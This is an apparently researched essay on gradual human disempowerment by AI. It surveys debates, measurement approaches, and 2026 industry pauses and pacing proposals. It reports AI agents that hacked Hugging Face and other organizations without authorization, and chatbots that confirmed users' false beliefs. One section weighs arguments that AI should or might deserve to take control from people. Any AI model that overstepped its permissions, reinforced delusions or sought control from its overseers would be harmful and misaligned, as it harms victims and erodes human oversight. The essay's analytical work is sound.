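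Kulveit's best-known example of formal power without real power is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, and that the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by peaceful surrenders. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and James II lost his throne, and the reader argued that later monarchs gave way because they knew what could happen to them.

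Force established that kings could not rule without Parliament, but monarchs later lost much of their remaining power without a fight. In 1708 Queen Anne became the last monarch to refuse a bill passed by Parliament. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown lands in return for a fixed yearly payment. The lands still formally belong to the monarch, who cannot sell them or keep their profits. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, but its leader was back in office the following April, and no monarch has dismissed a British government since.

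This is good evidence that a title to property can outlast control over it. It is weaker evidence that everyone could lose power, because kings lost their powers to ministers and members of parliament who wanted them, and AI systems that only followed instructions would not want power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 essay, Kulveit complained that people who dismiss the danger keep moving the hard part of the problem, like the ball in a shell game. If he says people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he asks why the state would, they point to another system. He also thinks people tend to flinch away from the subject.

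This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the state and the economy to save each other. But systems do support one another, and Davidson asked why they would stop, given that they start out serving people fairly well. In the earlier model of linked losses, the answer depends on whether the share passed between systems is positive or negative, which nobody has measured. Even if people do tend to flinch, that doesn't show who is right.

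### What a truthful adviser can do

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also doubts that everyone would lose power. He has said that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output, so a few people in control could cheaply keep the rest alive. But 1% of world output is only about $140 a person a year, and the people who received it would still have no say.

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, considers what would help most if the danger were real. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends technology that keeps people economically useful for longer. Greenblatt expects this to help little, because firms already have huge incentives to build such tools and the tools may speed up AI development. He thinks making companies publish their most capable models would be hard, and also dangerous because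 some users might build biological weapons. He supports redistribution and democracy but thinks working on them now would achieve less for the effort than other work.

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replied that people will be in a better position if they have more power when AI starts to overtake them. He also thinks progress in how people work with machines depends heavily on who attempts it, and gives Steve Jobs as an example.

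Greenblatt prefers three other measures:

- AI companies would have to let outside firms retrain their models, so that these firms could compete to make AI loyal to its users.
- Everyone would have an AI representative that invested their money and warned them if a company or government was slipping out of its owners' or voters' control.
- Companies would release new models often, so that the public knew what AI could do and had tools nearly as good as the companies' own.

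Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that AI representatives would help but thinks they would not be enough. For illustration, he supposes that people now have 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states 20% each. If AI then doubled what people could do but multiplied what companies and states could do by ten, people's share would fall to 23%. A company's AI systems could also work towards a single plan, while millions of personal representatives would serve people who disagreed with each other. Kulveit thinks people would still need a state committed to empowering its citizens. His group tried to study how AI systems of unequal strength bargain with one another, but dropped almost all of the work for lack of money.

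Good advice also doesn't give people the means to act on it. One critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what an unskilled worker's representative was supposed to do once robots had made the worker's labour worthless. An honest adviser could have warned Hammer Co.'s owner in the third year that soon nobody at the firm would know how to buy steel, but acting on the warning would still have meant paying two buyers that the competitor did without.

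Advice may also have to reach nearly everyone. If half the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. The ozone treaty shows that governments can act together on a warning. But its members had affordable substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and AI companies may have no equally profitable substitute for giving AI more control.

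Greenblatt thinks leaders and shareholders could avoid losing power without making any such deal, because each would selfishly reject arrangements that threatened their own position. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that competition might remove the people who did this. If AI can work through the equivalent of a long meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its human directors to decide may not survive.

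Much depends on whether keeping humans in control weakens a group once or continually. A group that loses 20% of its strength relative to its rivals in a single step still has 80% after fifty years, while one that loses 3% every year has only 22%. Greenblatt expects the loss to be closer to a one-time drop. If he is right, competition would weaken groups that keep humans in control without eliminating them.

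### Whether handing over control is a loss

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving decisions to them in a world of much more capable AI to letting a ten-year-old make big choices. He thinks that if aligned AI would govern better, it could be a grave mistake for humans to keep control. A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* went further and accepted human disempowerment as long as a better and smarter system replaced people.

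Another view is that AI systems might deserve control. One reader of Millidge's essay compared them to humanity's children and thought people could come to care about them morally, as some aristocrats came to value the welfare of others above the dominance of their own class. A second reader replied that anyone can learn to approve of whoever takes over. Approval that people adopt because they have lost control doesn't show that the result is good. The comparison with children also assumes that AI systems have experiences that matter, which would not be true in Bostrom's scenario of a rich economy with nobody conscious in it.

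For someone who cares only about results, wiser rule by AI would be an improvement if people could be sure of getting it. But they would have to judge the AI's wisdom and loyalty before they had seen it govern, and tests may not reveal rare failures. Depending on AI would not guarantee good treatment either, since people treat pigs far worse than dogs although both depend on them. This weakens the hope some people have that AI would look after humans as humans look after their pets.

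Other people value self-government for its own sake. Many colonial subjects wanted independence even when they expected their new governments to be less efficient. A perfectly benevolent AI government would still take something away from people who hold this view, although they might accept the loss in return for an end to war or disease.

Delegation alone isn't necessarily a loss. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up decisions for a few hours and gets better ones in return. Davidson's argument is strongest for arrangements like this, where people can still change their minds. People who can take back control from a wiser AI may do so at the wrong time, but giving up that ability would mean trusting one generation's judgement of the AI for as long as the arrangement lasted.

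## How human influence can be measured, and what has been found

Anyone deciding whether to hand over more control would want to know how much people still have. Researchers can study how much people use AI, how well they judge its output, or whether they can still change the outcome. At Hammer Co., they could count the steel orders that software places, quiz the board on the software's proposals, or find out whether the owner could get a different plant built. Only the last would measure influence, and it is by far the hardest to carry out.

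### A committee of five

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the American research organization RAND propose a way to measure influence over group decisions. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

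Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva decide by majority vote how a town spends a grant. Any three of them can win, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all made up of people. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce human influence over such a decision.

In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the town automates some of the work and abolishes Dev's and Eva's seats, any two of the remaining three members can win a vote. Dev and Eva lose all their influence, but Ana gains some.

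In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the decision-makers. If they take over Dev's and Eva's seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. If the two systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win if one person votes with them, so the people can defeat them only if all three vote together.

In AI agenda control, people keep every vote but AI chooses the options. Suppose the members rank three projects as follows:

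- Ana and Ben: road, library, pool
- Carla and Dev: library, pool, road
- Eva: pool, road, library

In head-to-head votes, the road beats the library three to two, the library beats the pool four to one, and the pool beats the road three to two. Software that picks which two projects the committee votes on can therefore make any of the three projects win, even though everyone votes freely. Preferences rarely form a cycle like this, but software can always defeat a popular project by leaving it off the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw.

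The table compares the committees. Its last column assumes that people vote at random and that AI members always vote alike.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions of people only | How often the result matches Ana's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10, with three members each | 10 | 69% |
| Dev and Eva removed | 3, with two members each | 3 | 75% |
| Dev and Eva replaced by AI | 10, with three members each | 1 | 63% |
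| Carla, Dev and Eva replaced by AI | 10, with three members each | 0 | 50% |
| Five people, AI picks the shortlist | 10, with three people and the AI system each | 0 | 69% of votes on the shortlist |

The last row counts the software as a member because no group of people can guarantee the library if the software may leave it off the shortlist. The minimal coalitions have grown from three members to four even though people have less control than before, so size alone can be misleading. In this example, simply letting any member add a project to the shortlist removes the software's power.

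### The end state and what the model leaves out

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If the town let one AI system decide everything, that system alone would be the coalition. The economist Kenneth Arrow called a single member with this power a dictator.

Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to reverse such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Only the first comes from the structure of the decision, since the other two depend on facts that the model doesn't contain, such as how many people still know how to do the work.

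A system can have only one minimal coalition without people having lost control to AI. For example, a jury of twelve that must be unanimous has only one, the whole jury. A fall in the number of minimal coalitions is therefore a warning only if who belongs to them also changes.

Another limit is that a count of people with the right to decide would show no change at Hammer Co., where the owner could decide alone in both the first year and the tenth. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to notice that the software now wrote all the proposals. The seven people who reportedly approved Starbucks Korea's "tank" campaign would also count as seven deciders, however little they had read. The model covers only decisions, so it leaves out the influence people have because a firm or state needs their work. And an AI member that voted as Ana told it to would in effect give Ana a second vote.

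Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Override rates are easy to misread. If AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 has the same 5% override rate as one who overrides 50 at random and catches two or three of the errors. Airports use a better method to test baggage screeners, inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners find. This measures the quality of people's judgement, but not whether anyone acts on it.

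RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Until researchers apply these audits to real institutions, the theoretical model mainly helps people ask who can still block or change a decision.

### What people hand over in conversation

The largest study of individual users is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

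They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered.

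A conversation seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and his colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". Asking whether to send a message now would be mild, for example, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life would be severe.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
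|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | For each, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
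| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

The severe cases include chatbots that confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence services were stalking them. In other conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted this and said the messages hadn't sounded like them. The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

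The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed, so the researchers could not identify the cause.

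Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were lower than average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but higher than average when they had adopted distorted beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were distorted. This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. In a separate test with 360 invented prompts, scores from an Anthropic model that rates answers for training neither clearly favored nor penalized disempowering ones.

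The data come from one company's product, and Anthropic employed two of the four researchers. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user kept returning for advice or quietly ignored it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "mild" case "moderate" would count as close. Severe cases are so rare that even a few errors matter. If the software wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add about 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate.

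*Who's in Charge?* mainly tracks the quality of people's judgement. The paper notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, a worker might be right about her own values and see clearly that AI is about to make her job worthless, but be unable to do anything about it.

### Who does the work and who checks it

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition of "leads" in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

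The share of tasks in which Claude did most of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months at Anthropic, the company that develops it. That is a large change in who does the work, even allowing for the limits of the measure. It tracks use, and Bodkin and his colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it. Anthropic also had its own models do the rating. Finally, a threshold can exaggerate a change. If Claude's part in each of 100 similar tasks grew from 45% to 55%, the number of tasks in which it did most of the work would jump from zero to 100.

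Other studies look at whether people still check what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

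| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in writing | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. People therefore reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number left unreviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments about as often as before and approved twice as many changes without commenting.

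The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this measure would not reveal defects that appear slowly, or code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer's work before and after the developer adopted AI. They had no such comparison for the company-wide fall in review, so they could only describe it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending, so its experience may not be typical.

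Findings from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organizations and found that the share of changes reviewed by people was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

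The decline in comments was clearer. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. These figures suggest that reviewers were dividing a similar amount of attention across much more code.

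Fewer comments may also mean cleaner code, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. If a team lacked adequate understanding of a quarter of its work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it lacked adequate understanding of only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has tried these audits. They would measure judgement much better than a count of comments does, but staff who understood their work perfectly might still be unable to stop its release.

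Evidence from outside software is more limited. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on an MIT study, based largely on interviews, of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They found that professional and technical staff who used generative AI increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out. Some customer service workers, for example, now monitor a chatbot's conversations with customers. They found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required, and employers had a lot of freedom to decide how jobs changed.

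The study, which Google helped fund, covers early experiments at companies that agreed to take part. It shows how people use AI at work but provides little evidence of how much influence they have. A supervisor may have more influence than before if they can stop the chatbot and change its instructions, but has very little if they have to approve 500 answers an hour. Over time, supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over, as Bainbridge warned.

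### Labour's share of income

According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, how far large companies rely on it for important decisions, how much of culture it creates, and how often lawmakers and courts use it. Most of these indicators would again measure how much AI is used. The researchers don't specify what level should cause alarm.

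Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have power partly because the economy needs their work, so labour's share of income comes closer to measuring influence. If AI replaced that work, wages should make up a shrinking share of what the economy produces. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% is a share of national income, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a fall.

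The low figure fits their theory but is weak evidence for it. Labour's share of income was around 64% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and much of the decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, before firms had AI that could write or program. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of very profitable firms and changes in how statisticians measure income.

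Labour's share of income can also fall without any loss of influence. When gas prices soared in 2022, profits took a much larger part of Norway's income, but Norwegians could vote and strike as before. The share can also stay the same while many people lose their bargaining power. If a firm dismisses half its staff and doubles everyone else's pay, labour's share doesn't change. A fall would be more worrying if it was largest in the industries that had adopted the most AI, and if the number of people in work fell too.

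### Looking for influence directly

Political scientists have tried to measure influence by comparing what people want with what they get. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy, along with surveys of what people with different incomes thought of them. Average citizens seemed to have almost no influence of their own after they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organized interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and that each group got its way on about half of the rest.

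Human influence is difficult to measure because, as long as people want what a system delivers, nobody can tell whether they are steering it. Researchers therefore need cases in which people want something else. They could record when staff, customers or voters object to AI recommendations that affect them, and whether the recommendations are followed anyway. If some government offices adopted AI years before similar ones did, researchers could also compare how often public objections changed a decision in each.

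Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. For example, a hospital could run one ward for a day without its AI system. Hammer Co. could have tried to buy a month's steel without software soon after its two buyers retired. If it had overpaid by 5%, the owner would have known how much extra it cost to buy steel that way. If nobody had known which supplier to call, the owner would have learned that the firm could no longer buy steel without the software.

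## Whether people would notice and respond in time

Two critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect societies to respond to bad news by fixing the problem. Similarly, if Hammer Co.'s owner had tried and failed to buy a month's steel without software, they could still have hired a new buyer.

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and concludes that work on them can wait. He considers work on AI takeovers and coups urgent because by the time either becomes apparent, it may be too late to resist. A slow loss of influence, he argues, would give people years to study it, and they would understand it much better then than they do now. They could also use powerful AI to help, as long as the AI wasn't sabotaging the work. And if everyone were about to lose everything, they would have a huge incentive to prevent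 it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, as he does Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenario, for example, automation never angers enough voters to stop it. In the earlier model of linked losses, this means assuming that each system always adds to the losses of the others.

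### What Jedlička would add

People react to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, AI companies will face public anger if people blame AI for layoffs caused by an employer's own bad decisions.

Anger can lead to organized action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. But he also expects people to organize in support of AI. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and anyone else whose income depends on AI could become a bloc of "AI-loyalists".

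He expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has long protected workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither has to follow the United States. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

Personal relationships with AI could also affect how AI develops. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away. Children who grow up with such machines may later defend them, while others may rebel because they feel the machines limit their freedom.

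Several of these mechanisms can speed up a loss of influence as easily as slow it down. Loyalists and people who love their AI companions, for example, would defend automation. Adding these mechanisms to the scenarios makes the future harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

His main new idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. This is a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity could happen years before the technology exists, and might even prevent the technological singularity, which would make the prediction self-defeating. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't count.

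This could happen, but the idea is hard to test, because Jedlička thinks nobody can predict when such a break would come or who would win. He also notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He makes a good case that people would respond, but leaves open whether they would succeed.

### Whether the response would still work

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people respond by striking, voting and agreeing on the facts, and that AI would weaken all three. A dispute in the British newspaper industry shows how new technology can weaken strikes. For decades, London's printers could stop a newspaper from appearing by walking out. In January 1986, nearly 6,000 employees of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers went on strike over his plans for a new computerized plant at Wapping. He dismissed them and printed the papers there with other workers. The strikers demonstrated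 outside the plant for a year and then gave up.

The workers had noticed the threat and organized against it, as Jedlička would expect, but the company no longer needed them. Courts and police also helped the company, so technology was only part of the reason they failed. The Hollywood writers of 2023, whom the studios still needed, did better.

Voters can respond only to problems they hear about. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible crises crowd out slow, unseen ones. Each emergency takes money and analysts away from the offices that study long-term dangers, until hardly anyone is left who could recognize such a danger. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15–20 years, or after 25–35 with standard safeguards. These numbers follow from equations that Sahoo chose, so they illustrate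 the argument but are not evidence for it.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

The best evidence for Davidson's view may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Two years later, two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the thinning. They later banned CFCs, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

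Several conditions helped the Montreal Protocol besides the small number of CFC producers and the restrictions on trade with non-members. DuPont, the largest producer, supported limits from 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also detect cheating from far away, so the treaty had the kind of monitoring that Ostrom found in commons that lasted. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

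Ozone depletion also did not weaken the governments that had to respond to it, which had the same powers in 1987 as in 1974. The case is therefore less encouraging for a loss of human influence, because people who responded late would have less power to act.

Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and need at least 50 to force firms and governments to change. If they lose 2 points a year, they have 25 years, just enough for a response as slow as the one to CFCs, which took 22 years from the first warning to the end of production in rich countries. If they lose 5 points a year, they have only 10. AI might speed up research and negotiations, as Davidson hopes, but people would still have to believe the warning.

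### AI companies in 2026

Events in 2026 are testing whether competitors can slow down. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was serious.

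In July, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Others came from Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), published when the letter had fewer signatures. The signatories warned that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all of them. Kaplan's two positions are consistent, because someone can refuse to slow down alone and still support a limit that applies to everyone.

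That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its systems had broken into three organizations. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) and used the time to add monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it trains and tests AI. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Both companies therefore slowed down without an agreement, though only partly and briefly.

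In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace across the industry. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees.
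- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Competition law could make the second step illegal. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei proposes limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Other AI executives also called for a slowdown, but China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

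On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so it provides for monitoring but not penalties.

AI companies kept releasing models. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over safety concerns, but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Anthropic and Google also had new models by then, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

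### How much the companies slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November a law based on five principles, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he called these measures experiments and said that self-regulation wasn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

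Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much pauses would slow development. Postponing Anthropic's training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting 14 days before every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and waiting 60–90 days would delay it by about two months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

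If these estimates are roughly right, the response so far falls well short of Jedlička's social singularity. Some lawmakers want to do much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

How much more American companies could slow down on their own depends partly on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so the American lead shrinks less than the companies might fear. On these figures, American companies could delay for some months without China's agreement, but not for the many years of slower development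 that Lifland thinks it will take to make AI safe.

The table compares the race with the problem that the Montreal Protocol solved.

| Condition | CFCs | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes |
| Profitable substitute | Yes | None that earns as much |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes, in the air | Partly, if evaluators work inside the companies |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None, since the accord is voluntary |
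| Delay leaves governments as strong as before | Yes | Disputed |

Visible incidents prompted the summer's pauses. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, but he had cited the Hugging Face attack when he first called for a slowdown. A hacked company can notice and complain, but some attacks still went unreported for months. Google disclosed in September, only after a newspaper asked, that its AI had hacked three companies in May. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A gradual fall in workers' bargaining power leaves no such record to search. The pauses therefore show that companies can react to alarming behaviour by their AI, but they provide very little evidence about whether people would react to a slow loss of influence through AI that behaves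 well.

### Decisions reserved for people

Sahoo recommends that governments require people, rather than AI, to make the most important public decisions, even if AI would choose better, because people who never deliberate lose the ability to do so. This remedy is a poor one to postpone, because a government that can introduce a tax within a few years may need a generation to replace officials who knew how to do the work.

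Any organization with faster rivals would have a reason to evade the rule, and could easily do so by having someone sign whatever the software proposed. Starbucks Korea's seven approvers would probably have satisfied the rule. Inspectors would have to check whether people understood what they had signed, and would soon be under pressure to let AI do the checking.

### Taxes on AI use

A tax on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages fall. *Position*, a paper by Lucas Irwin and two colleagues, proposes charging AI companies a percentage of the price of the tokens they sell. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

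AI companies could evade the tax by reporting too few tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and customers never see some of the tokens a model uses to reason. Irwin and his colleagues want cloud providers to check the reported counts. If that fails, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. They admit that nobody can yet check the counts reliably without access to a model's inner workings. Firms could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers. The United States might threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services.

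Irwin and his colleagues propose taxing only final consumption and exempting AI that businesses use to produce something else. Hammer Co. would therefore pay no tax on its purchasing software. The tax would raise money from AI but do little to discourage firms from replacing their staff.

The tax would also shift the burden to the state, which could come to neglect its citizens as some oil states do. Irwin and his colleagues therefore want governments to pass the tax while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. But they also suggest phasing it in only once AI profits become enormous, when AI companies would have much more money to lobby against it.

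### AI delegates

Like Greenblatt, Davidson sees a use for AI representatives. He thinks many problems in overseeing an automated state could be solved if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. The AI could read every bill and object to the harmful parts, which would spare citizens the sort of effort that kept small shareholders away from annual meetings.

The companies that built the delegates would have a reason to make them lenient towards those companies, and governments might prefer delegates that rarely objected. Davidson wonders whether society would choose to give people truthful AI and whether people would trust it. The burden would shift to whoever checked that the delegates were loyal. Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt applies even to perfectly loyal delegates, since people would still need a state committed to empowering them.

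### Rules for AI-made culture

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes rules to keep people involved in making and choosing culture. An index would combine measures of how much popular work people mainly create themselves, how much of its distribution they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A sharp fall in any of these would lead to a review. Assemblies of citizens selected by lot would set binding limits. Sahoo would also require companies to get permission before releasing a new type of cultural AI, fearing that people might not recognize the harm afterwards.

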